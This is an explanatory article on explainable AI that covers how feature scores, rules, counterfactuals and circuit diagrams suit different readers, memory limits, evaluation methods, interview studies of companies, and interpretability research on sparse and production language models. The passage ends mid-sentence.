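# Explaining AI systems to people with limited memory and attention, and to the developers who build them

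## Who an explanation is for, and what limits its reader

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system works in general. Research began with the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed rules obtained from human specialists. It revived in the 2010s with the spread of neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data and contain no written reasons for it. The readers of explanations fall roughly into two groups. End users did not build the system, but they use its output or are affected by it. Developers build, train, test or study the model. An accurate explanation can still fail either group, because people hold only a few items in mind at once and seldom put much effort into checking what they read.

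### One refusal, four explanations

An invented case is useful for comparing the main kinds of explanation. A bank uses a neural network to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and it lends to anyone whose estimate is at least 0.60. One applicant earns €30,000 a year, owes €13,500, has a credit history of two years and missed a payment last spring. The network's estimate for her is 0.48, so the bank refuses the loan.

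The bank could explain this with feature attribution, which gives each input a signed score for how far it pushed the output up or down. SHAP, a popular method of this kind, starts from a baseline, here the network's average output over past applicants, and the scores account for the whole distance from there to the applicant's own result:

0.70 (baseline) + 0.06 (income) + 0.03 (steady job) − 0.05 (missed payment) − 0.17 (debt) − 0.09 (short credit history) = 0.48

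Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likens the scores to the coefficients of a linear regression, but in a network the effect of one input can depend on the others. Suppose that high debt alone would lower the output by 0.10 and a short history alone by 0.02, while the two together lower it by 0.26. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each input's effect. Debt lowers the output by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.24 if it is added after the short history, so its average effect is 0.17. The same calculation gives the history 0.09. The two scores add up to exactly 0.26, but neither predicts the effect of changing that input alone. If this applicant had an ordinary amount of debt and nothing else changed, her output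 would rise by 0.24, to 0.72, rather than by the 0.17 that a reader of the sum would expect.

The bank could also give a short set of rules. It refuses applicants whose debt exceeds 40 percent of their income and whose credit history is under three years, refuses those who missed three or more payments in the past year, and approves everyone else. Or it could offer a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been €9,000 instead of €13,500. Finally, an engineer could describe the network's internals. For example, a group of units in a middle layer might become active when high debt and a short credit history occur together, and this activity might lower the final output. Researchers call such a part of a network a circuit once they have identified the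 computation it carries out.

The applicant wants to get a loan or to contest the refusal. The counterfactual gives her a target if she wants the loan. If she wants to contest the refusal, she may do better with the scores, which could show that she was penalized for a missed payment when she never missed one. The circuit is useless to her. A loan officer has to decide whether to trust the recommendation and then face the customer, and the rules help because they also cover the next application. The engineer wants to know whether the network will go wrong on other people's applications. A counterfactual for one person reveals very little about that, but scores can help. In a well-known case that Broniatowski recounts, an image classifier took a husky for a wolf, and a map of the influential parts of the picture showed that it had relied on the snow in the background, which is a fault a developer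 can fix.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches explanation methods to readers in much the same way. It classes bankers as high in domain knowledge and low in technical knowledge, developers as the reverse, and customers as low in both. It assigns counterfactuals to bankers, auditors and customers, circuits to developers, and feature scores to developers and auditors only. Engineers are in fact the main audience for explanation tools inside companies. The paper bases its matches on reasoning about roles, not on trials with readers.

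Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. They wanted to know how a system fails as much as how it works, and some needed to understand it well enough to explain it to someone else, as the loan officer does. Nearly all had held more than one role. All 18 had postgraduate degrees, so the interviews are weak evidence about bank customers.

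### What a reader can hold in mind

Six numbers make up the sum above, and anyone who wants to reason with it has to keep several of them in mind at once. People hold and manipulate information during a task in working memory, which is small. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* (1956) put the span of immediate recall at about seven items. Its more durable finding was that the limit applies to the number of units, which Miller called chunks, and hardly at all to how much information each one contains. People could repeat back about nine binary digits and about five one-syllable words, although a word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about ten times as much information as a binary digit. The string CIAFBINSA is nine letters to a reader who knows nothing of American government agencies, but three chunks (CIA, FBI and NSA) to one who does.

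The estimate of seven items was too high. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) reviewed a wide range of experiments and estimated a limit of three to five chunks, averaging about four, when people are prevented from silently rehearsing or grouping items. Some researchers dispute that memory has a fixed number of slots. In their account, described in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, people can store any number of items, but the items compete for a shared resource, so each added item makes memory of the others less precise.

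Neither account gives a maximum number of lines for a refusal letter. Cowan excluded experiments in which the display stayed visible during recall, because people can then look again and refill the store, and an applicant can reread a letter in the same way. The limit matters when the reader has to combine pieces of information. To apply the first rule, the applicant divides her debt by her income, compares the result with 40 percent, and remembers the answer while she checks the length of her credit history. Intermediate results take up room in the same store. Cowan points to tasks that require this kind of constant updating and remain difficult with as few as three items.

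Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed for the design of teaching, separates the sources of such effort. Intrinsic load comes from the subject and grows with the number of elements that a person must process together because they depend on one another, as debt and credit history do in this network. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, such as scores in alphabetical order or a legend on another page, and adds to the intrinsic load. Sweller's theory also had a third category, germane load, for the effort that goes into learning, but *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* quotes the researcher Kalyuga's objection that it is "essentially indistinguishable from intrinsic load". Many now treat it as the working memory that a learner devotes to the intrinsic part. The two-way division is more useful to whoever writes the bank's letter,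 because better layout removes extraneous load, while intrinsic load falls only if the explanation leaves something out or the reader already knows more.

Knowing more helps because long-term memory supplies the chunks, so the length of an explanation, measured in chunks, depends on who is reading it. A loan officer reads "debt-to-income of 45 percent on a two-year file" as one familiar type of customer, while the applicant has to put the phrase together from its parts. An engineer who reads network diagrams every day has different chunks and may have none for credit. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, list the user's expertise among the things that should determine the form of an explanation. They suspect that specialists may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

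A newly defined term becomes a chunk only with practice. Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught 20 people to regroup binary digits and rename each group, so that 101 became 5. After five or ten minutes of study, everyone's span increased, but by less than the size of the groups would predict. Smith then practiced at length himself and could recall about 40 binary digits in a row. Miller concluded that the translation has to be nearly automatic, or a person loses the next group while translating the last. Readers face the same difficulty when an explanation introduces its own vocabulary, and experiments on rule sets have since measured the burden that newly defined concepts place on them.

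### What people ask for when they ask why

A short, well-arranged explanation can still answer the wrong question. Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He complained that most designers of explainable AI relied on their own intuition rather than on this research.

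On this account, people's why-questions are contrastive. They ask why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. If the applicant's foil is her own approval next year, debt is a good answer. If her foil is a colleague who owes just as much and got the loan, the answer is the colleague's longer credit history, even though the network and the refusal are the same. *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017) argues that a contrast also makes explaining easier, because the explainer needs to know only how the two cases differ and can ignore the causes they share. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) acknowledges that philosophers still dispute whether all explanations take this form.

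People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes out of very many, with predictable biases in the choice. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. Someone told that "applicants with short histories default more often" will still want to know why. Explanation is also social, because in conversation the explainer adjusts to what the other person seems to believe already. A loan officer can do this when talking to an applicant, but a printed list of scores is the same for everyone.

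It is less certain how far this applies to machines, because the survey covers people explaining everyday events to people. Miller's case for applying it relies on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect human kinds of explanation from them. That seems plausible for an applicant, but much less so for an engineer with a faulty network, who may want the long list of causes that others would find tiresome.

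Broniatowski's report for NIST instead distinguishes those two readers by the kind of memory each relies on. It builds on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store information both as a verbatim record of the precise details and as one or more gists, which keep the meaning and drop the detail. When people make a decision, they prefer the least precise version that still lets them make the distinction they need. For a rejected application to rent a flat, the detailed account consists of the coefficients of the landlord's model and a sum that falls below a threshold. The gist is that the applicant has no rental history and should establish one. Broniatowski reserves the word "explanation" for the detailed account and calls the gist an "interpretation", although most of the field uses the two words interchangeably.

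Experts rely on gist more than novices do when working in their own field. Broniatowski gives the example of a program that sorts accounts into two equally common classes and is right 26.7 percent of the time. A novice ranks it below one that is right 52.4 percent of the time. An expert sees that the second program is no better than tossing a coin, while the first becomes 73.3 percent accurate if its answers are swapped. The engineer needs to be able to get from the details to the gist unaided, but the applicant lacks that ability and depends on somebody else to do it correctly.

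### Faithfulness against brevity

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes, rather than what sounds plausible. Reducing an explanation to a gist can easily make it less faithful. Suppose the bank's engineers obtained their two rules by fitting a short list to the network's outputs, and the list agrees with the network on 93 of every 100 past applications. Under the first rule, the applicant has to bring her debt down to 40 percent of her income, or €12,000. She repays €1,500 and applies again, but the bank refuses her again because, for someone with her record, the network's output reaches 0.60 only when the debt falls to €9,000. The engineers could add an exception for very short histories, and another for very short histories with a high income. Each exception would make the list match the network more closely, but after enough of them nobody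 could keep the list in mind.

According to Broniatowski, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to simple stand-ins for complex models because a stand-in that is accurate near one case doesn't show how far that accuracy extends or whether it declines gradually or abruptly. She wants institutions to use a simple model directly when the stakes are high. If the bank used the two rules to make its decisions, the explanation would be brief and perfectly faithful, but the bank would decide 7 applications in 100 differently from the network, perhaps for the worse. Broniatowski adds that rule lists are simple mainly to people with some training in data science. The applicant might therefore gain less from the change than the engineer.

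The counterfactual is brief for another reason. It is exactly true of the network but covers only one change to one application. With an ordinary credit history and the same €13,500 of debt, the output would have been 0.64, which is also enough for a loan, but the applicant learns this only if the bank decides to tell her. American credit rules show how hard it is for an explanation to be both selective and accurate. Under Regulation B, a lender must disclose the "principal reasons" for a refusal, which invites it to leave others out, and must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

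### Testing an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort experiments that test whether an explanation works into three levels by how closely they involve people. Functionally-grounded evaluation is inexpensive and involves no people. The researcher picks a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in a list, and computes it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, uses the same name for tests of how well an explanation reflects the model, and warns that such tests can be very hard to construct for feature scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in, for example by showing that readers do better with shorter lists.

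In human-grounded evaluation, real people do a simplified task. Volunteers with no banking experience might see two explanations of a refusal and choose the better one. Their choice shows which explanation is more appealing, but an unfaithful explanation can be appealing. Forward simulation is a stricter test, in which the volunteer receives an explanation and a new application and predicts the network's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, the volunteer works out what would have to change for the network to approve the application. Someone who had learned only the bank's two rules would answer €12,000 in our applicant's case and fail. This kind of test can therefore reveal a problem when the reader is confused or the explanation is unfaithful, but it cannot easily show which is the cause.

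Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on the real task, with the people who do it. Loan officers would decide actual files with and without the explanation, and the researcher would count their errors, including over-reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much an explanation from another human helps. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and the survey of language models found that they are rare. Results from the cheaper levels do not necessarily carry over to the real task. A volunteer who predicts the network's output perfectly has shown a good understanding of the network, but a loan officer has to judge when the network is mistaken, and an applicant has to find €4,500. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which simplified tasks and formal measures predict success at the real task.

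## Explanation tools in companies, where engineers are the main audience

Companies that adopted explanation tools in the late 2010s gave them mainly to their own engineers and judged them largely by formal measures that did not involve anyone reading the explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) documented this through interviews with about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations.

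### Who received explanations in 2020

About twenty of the fifty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They hoped to use them to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, detect when incoming data drifted from the training data, get their models through internal audits, and give customers reasons. The other thirty or so described what organisations were already doing. Feature attribution was by far the most common method, usually using Shapley values, the calculation behind SHAP.

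Bhatt and colleagues describe eight uses in detail. Engineers read the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators read them in the other three. Loan officers and moderators are also end users, but the explanation did not go to the borrower, the insured driver or the person whose post was removed in any of the eight.

For loans, insurance and malicious reviews, the organisations judged explanations by completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output, as they did for the refused loan. Elsewhere they used measures such as the size of the smallest change that would flip the output. All of these are functionally-grounded measures in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense.

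Many organisations also informally compared the explanation with what a specialist would have said, and treated the specialist as correct. This is risky because if a model relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation will look absurd to a specialist. A company that keeps only the explanations its specialists like may discard the ones that reveal faults. But specialists are sometimes right to be suspicious. One company that explains credit models for banks found that LIME, a method that makes random variations of an input and fits a simple model to the results, often gave explanations that clashed with intuition. Other researchers have traced part of LIME's instability to the random sampling.

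The same company hoped to eventually show explanations to borrowers. Its format turned the scores into percentages, as in "55% of the decision was decided by your age". In the invented loan refusal, the five scores add up to 0.40, ignoring their signs, so the applicant would read that her debt made up 42.5 percent of the decision. She would not learn how far she was from approval or how much debt to repay.

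Companies had several reasons for holding explanations back from the people affected. Specialists often disagreed with the explanations, and some organisations wanted a specialist to check each one before a customer saw it. Counterfactuals could describe changes that nobody could make. Three organisations worried that explanations would leak information about the model or the people in its training data. An insurer wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation took too long, and when the insurer let it run, the results were mostly outliers that influenced everyone's premium. Many organisations also had no clear idea what they wanted an explanation for. One research scientist said that managers promoted explainability strongly, but that it sometimes became a formality.

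### News recommendation in 2026

Six years later, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times*, about the software that recommends articles. None of the organisations reported using an explainability algorithm for any purpose, although one interviewee thought engineers on the team probably used feature attribution.

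Engineers at these organisations debug mostly by hand. They pick a few users and look at what the system recommends to them, or compare one user's reading history with those of the most similar users. One team rescales all its scores to run from 0 to 1, so colleagues can tell a high score from a low one. Three organisations have dashboards that help engineers discuss the recommendations with editors. Editors can object to things an engineer might not think to measure. At one organisation, the system linked a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, and the editors told the engineers the pairing might be inappropriate.

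Readers get very little explanation of their recommendations. One engineer recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year. Others expected that an explanation beside every article would overload readers, or feared that it would prompt complaints to the newsroom. A data scientist doubted that explanations would set the product apart from its competitors. He or she also associated them with user controls, which make it harder for editors to push a story they consider important. Four interviewees were open to explaining recommendations later but had more urgent work, much of it on data infrastructure.

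Explanations in both periods went mainly to staff, but the stated reasons for keeping them from the public differ. In 2020 the obstacles were largely technical, while the news engineers mostly lacked the time to build explanations or doubted that readers wanted them. One reader enquiry in a year is weak evidence that readers are indifferent, because few would think to ask. The two studies do not show that companies gave up feature attribution between 2020 and 2026. Bhatt and colleagues sought out people who could describe explanations in use, whereas Kareem and colleagues chose news organisations for their variety, and some of those did not personalize their recommendations. A bad article recommendation also does far less harm than a wrongly refused loan, and news engineers do not face the model audits that banks do.

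### How an engineer uses an explanation

Engineers usually turn to an explanation because a model has made a mistake. One company in the 2020 interviews analyses video of drivers' faces, and its engineers start with false positives, such as clips where the network wrongly detected a smile. They then look at a heatmap, a form of feature attribution that colours each region of the picture by how much it influenced the output. For a smile detector, the heatmap should highlight the mouth.

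The company also trained a network on the same pictures to detect raised cheeks, and its heatmap highlighted the mouth too. People who smile tend to raise their cheeks, so the network could get the right answer from the mouth. Such a correlation is called spurious because it holds in the training data but isn't what the model is meant to detect. Both networks relied on the mouth, but this was a fault only in the cheek detector. An engineer can recognize the fault from the heatmap only if they have a clear idea of what the network should do.

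The next step is to test the suspicion, because heatmaps of this kind show how the output responds to tiny changes in the pixels, which may not predict the effect of a large one. An engineer could cover the mouth in a set of pictures, or collect pictures of people who squint without smiling, and see whether the detector still works. A content-moderation team in the same interviews runs a comparable test on text. It ranks the words of a misclassified post by influence, then changes the most influential ones to find the fewest changes that flip the result.

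If the test confirms the suspicion, the engineer can retrain the network with enough squinting, unsmiling faces that the mouth no longer predicts the answer, then compare the old and new versions on the same pictures. The video company also tried to make such faults easier to see in advance. To detect drowsiness, it trained a separate network for each sign, such as a yawn or closed eyes, and combined their outputs in a simple model that is easy to interpret.

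This procedure is slow because a person has to look at each heatmap, and the company had 100 million frames. Averaging the heatmaps was useless because the same pixel can show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next. The company's engineers considered grouping the heatmaps automatically, but someone would still have had to label the groups.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found similar routines. Model builders work with specialists to write test cases where they know how the model should behave, rank the inputs by importance, and compare versions of a model, often without good tools for the comparison. One consultant found the top-ranked inputs banal and learned more from the fifth and sixth. An explanation cut to three items for a customer would leave out what this consultant most wanted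 to see. Another practitioner got very different results from LIME on each run and found SHAP more consistent, but hesitated to call SHAP good enough. After release, the fault may lie outside the model, for instance in the software that feeds it data, and scores for the model's inputs are then of limited use.

### Data scientists who trusted charts they could not read

The procedure depends on an engineer who reads the scores correctly and is willing to doubt the model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists do either. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then gave 11 others, all at one large technology company, a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The data contained four of the common problems, and two came up in the questions participants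 had to answer.

| Problem | Form it took in the exercise | Participants who noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The average age, 38, in place of the real age for a tenth of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as three kinds of employer | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Two inputs for the same level of education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours in bands such as 30–60 and 60–90 | 3 |
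| Outdated data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 |
| Too few examples | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 |

Participants found about two and a half of the six problems on average, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. A data scientist could recognize the two problems that most people noticed from the question, with little help from a chart. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw that the model's predicted income jumped at age 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another did not fully understand what SHAP values were but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason.

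Six of the 11 used a generalized additive model (GAM), the main alternative to SHAP in the study, and five used SHAP. A GAM gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a chart of the curves is a complete description of the model. The SHAP charts explained a more complex model after it had been trained. The two models were almost equally accurate, at about 90 percent.

A larger survey then repeated the exercise with 197 people who had experience of machine learning. Half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts on which Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared at the top. The false charts lowered people's confidence in the model but did not make them significantly more likely to voice suspicions or significantly less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all participants rated the model ready for use. Only 5.6 percent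 could accurately explain the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and about half misunderstood it completely, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions.

Those who saw the GAM charts read them more accurately than those who saw SHAP's, and reported less mental effort. The models and the charts both differed, so the survey doesn't show how much of the benefit came from a simpler model and how much from a better chart. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model, though Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 expert and novice data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution*. They likewise found that novices used such tools out of curiosity, while experts were driven by efficiency and caution.

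### Why numbers impress people with and without AI training

The survey had no comparison group of laypeople. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students in a university AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing, and differed only in their explanations. One gave reasons in ordinary English, another only announced its moves, as in "I will move right", and the third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

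The numbers were Q-values, which a robot learns by trial and error. Each one estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring, and the robot takes the action with the highest value. Q-values can show which action the robot rates best but not why, and without labels a viewer could not easily tell which number belonged to which action.

Participants ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each robot, and their willingness to give it a second chance. The robot that gave reasons did best overall. The AI students had about 2.15 times the laypeople's odds of giving a higher rank to the robot with numbers, while the laypeople had about twice the students' odds of giving a higher rank to the robot that announced its moves. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but considered the robot with numbers more intelligent.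 The laypeople preferred the announcements on every measure except intelligence, where they had no detectable preference among the three robots.

Both groups read too much into the numbers, for different reasons. The students took them as evidence of an algorithm at work, although all three robots ran on the same one. Many also expected the numbers to be useful for debugging, though they admitted they could not interpret them. A few worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest value. Some laypeople took their own failure to understand the numbers as a sign of intelligence. One wrote of the numerical robot, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". They valued the plain announcements because these confirmed that the robot was doing what it said it would.

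These are impressions, nobody in the experiment had to act on an explanation, and the students were not yet practitioners. But their mistake resembles that of the data scientists who accepted the jump at age 38, and it suggests that training can give people a reason to trust a number before they know what it measures. The popularity of the robot that gave reasons is also a concern, because those reasons may not match how it chose its moves. Ehsan and colleagues generated its sentences with a method that produces what a person might plausibly have said while making the same moves.

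### Engineers as writers for patients

Engineers also usually have to produce explanations for everyone else. Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*, gave this job to 124 students in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. Sixty-three percent of students in the course had experience in data science, including internships and research, and 51 percent in software engineering. They had also had lectures, readings and a practical session on explanation methods.

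The assignment took about eight hours. It concerned an imaginary smartphone attachment that photographs the retina and grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by poorly controlled diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Each participant received a working model and a set of eye images, then designed web pages to explain the system in general and a single diagnosis. Participants also had to say who the pages were for and assess how well they had followed a policy.

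Abba Omar and colleagues assigned six policies at random, which varied in length and stated purpose. The short version was one sentence adapted from the White House *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which called for plain-language documentation and explanations that are "clear, timely, and accessible". The long version added a list of specific requirements, including an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. Each version came with one of two stated purposes (effective collaboration between people and AI, or the dignity of individuals) or with none.

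The research team scored every solution against nine requirements. A language model then repeated the scoring that required more judgement, and the team reviewed every disagreement and corrected 92 of 868 scores. Eighty-two percent of participants reported the diagnostic model's accuracy, and 68 percent explained the individual diagnosis in a way that at least a machine-learning expert could follow. Only 2 percent gave explanations that the team considered clear and accessible to end users.

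Almost everyone marked the parts of the retina that had influenced the diagnosis, but many added no text explaining how to read the markings. Eighty percent intended their explanation for medical professionals and 45 percent for patients, with many addressing both. The team had expected a good explanation to state what the grade meant, warn that it could be wrong, help the reader decide what to do next, and contain little else. Patients typically got more technical detail than the policy required and no advice on what to do next.

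A few participants misunderstood their tools, including one who printed the SHAP values for only the top row of pixels in the image. Far more wrote what they would have wanted to read themselves. Practitioners interviewed by Hong and colleagues called this the "curse of knowledge", meaning that model builders find it hard to tell what other people do not know. Thirty-one participants claimed to have evidence that their language was accessible, but the researchers agreed in only two cases. None offered a credible check of reading level, such as a readability score. One participant objected to the task itself, arguing that engineers should spend their time building systems and that polished English is not part of the job.

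The 2 percent figure depends on the researchers' judgement, since no nurse or patient read the pages. The researchers had interviewed clinicians and people with diabetes, and acknowledged that this might have led them to judge the pages more harshly than an ordinary user would. A company team might have access to a clinic, a designer or a patient, but the participants did not. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what engineers write on their own than of what companies publish.

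### Better guidance or a different process

More detailed guidance had little effect. The long policy did not make the language noticeably clearer, and the stated purpose had no significant effect on compliance. Participants who received the long version were more likely to explain how to report a problem, which the short version did not mention, but few of them did. Almost nobody named the organisation responsible for the device, although the first sentence of every policy required it. Some participants had compared policies, which could have blurred the differences. Even so, only 2 percent of solutions were judged accessible, and there is no sign that any of the six policies solved the problem.

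Abba Omar and colleagues recommend that each engineering student learn to write explanations by writing for one kind of reader, interviewing people who would use the device, revising the draft, and ideally trying it out on an end user. Medical schools already do something similar with actors who play patients. The researchers did not test these measures, but the measures do address the failure they observed. If a nurse cannot say what a page tells her to do next, the writer learns something that is not in any policy and still has time to revise the page.

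Companies already consult their specialists about what an explanation should show. A data scientist in healthcare told Hong and colleagues that doctors had named five things they always look at, and that a ranking of 200 inputs was no use to them. Choosing what to display took several rounds of discussion. This is one practitioner's account, and nobody measured whether the doctors then made better decisions, but it shows why an engineer would find it hard to make the selection alone.

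Sometimes the conversation about explanation has to happen before the model is built. The head of machine learning at an internet company described building models so that a higher grade average or law-school admission test score could never count against an applicant. This guarantee is easy for an applicant to remember and holds for every decision the model makes, although it doesn't explain why a particular person was turned down. Engineers have to build it into the model, because they can't add it later by writing a better explanation.

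## Circuit diagrams of language models, an explanation for researchers

Feature scores help an engineer find out which inputs a model relied on, but not what the model did with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps between input and output, and they publish their results as circuit diagrams, mostly for one another. This is hard to do for language models because a single neuron often becomes active on many unrelated kinds of text. A model probably has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Anyone tracing one concept through the model soon has more connections to follow than they can remember.

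One response is to train a model that is easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models that complete Python code.

### A model with few connections

A network's weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and a weight of zero means no connection. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

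The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave a switch to every node, meaning every neuron and every channel through which a layer reads or writes information. An automatic procedure then searched for the smallest set of nodes it could leave on while keeping the model's error at a fixed level, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 percent.

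Gao and colleagues switched nodes off by mean ablation, which freezes a node at its average activation over the training data so that it carries no information about the current text. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside the circuit, so the circuit was sufficient. Performance fell sharply when they froze only the circuit, so it was also necessary. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

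### The circuit that closes a string

In one task, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Suppose it has read `print("hello` and must choose between `")` and `')`. Two kinds of layer do the work. An MLP layer processes each token (a word or fragment of text) separately, while an attention layer copies information from one token to another. Within an attention layer, each head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from every earlier one, and copies a "value" mainly from the tokens where the two match. The circuit works as follows:

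1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active on both `("` and `('`. Gao and colleagues call it the quote detector.
2. A second neuron in that layer, the quote type classifier, is positive on `("` and negative on `('`.
3. In a later attention layer, one head uses the detector's output as its key. The last token always supplies the same positive query, so the head picks out the opening quotation mark and passes over `hello`.
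4. The head copies the classifier's output from that position as its value. If the classifier was positive, the model predicts `")`, and if it was negative, `')`.

The full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where each edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The nodes are the two neurons, the channels for query, key and value, and the points where these parts read from and write to the model's running store of information. Twelve separate items would be too many for working memory, but the four steps are about as many as Cowan estimated a person can hold. The diagram is complete for this task, but it omits the parts' 41 connections to the rest of the network. Some nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

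A second circuit decides whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and another head uses the average to decide whether the list is nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, so a long nested list looks flat. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite error.

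This is the best evidence in the paper that the diagrams can be useful to a person, because the researchers used their understanding of the circuit to predict outputs they had not yet seen, which amounts to forward simulation. But they had spent a long time working out the circuit, so the result is weak evidence of how well a colleague would do with only the finished diagram.

### What the small circuits cost

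Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about one researcher-day, including removing leftover nodes and checking each description by altering activations. The bracket diagram still leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections between them. The paper mainly measures interpretability by the number of edges in a circuit, which the researchers acknowledge is only a proxy. This measure is functionally grounded, and they did not test it on other readers.

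The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Nobody is likely to build a leading commercial model this way. As a partial remedy, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

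Ablation also has limits as a test. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that disabling a part can show that it matters without showing what it does. Their example is a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing it disrupts the bird's song, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song, which suggests that the sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream. Language models can also partly compensate for a missing attention head. The account of the quote circuit has more support than ablation alone could give, because the researchers also tested what the individual nodes did.

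### Attribution graphs for a production model

A company that wants to understand a model it already sells cannot start again with sparse weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, therefore leaves the model unchanged and trains a more readable stand-in for its MLP layers. The stand-in is made of "features", which here are internal units that often correspond to a recognizable concept, not the inputs scored in feature attribution. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, the largest stand-in had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Where the stand-in fails to reproduce the original, the researchers add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference.

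An attribution graph shows how the active features affected one another and the output on a single prompt. The strength of each edge is the first feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the second. The strengths of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. SHAP scores add up to an output in much the same way, but the graph does this for every intermediate step.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such a graph to study whether Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Texas when it completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", or has simply memorized the answer. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model also takes a shortcut that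 skips Texas.

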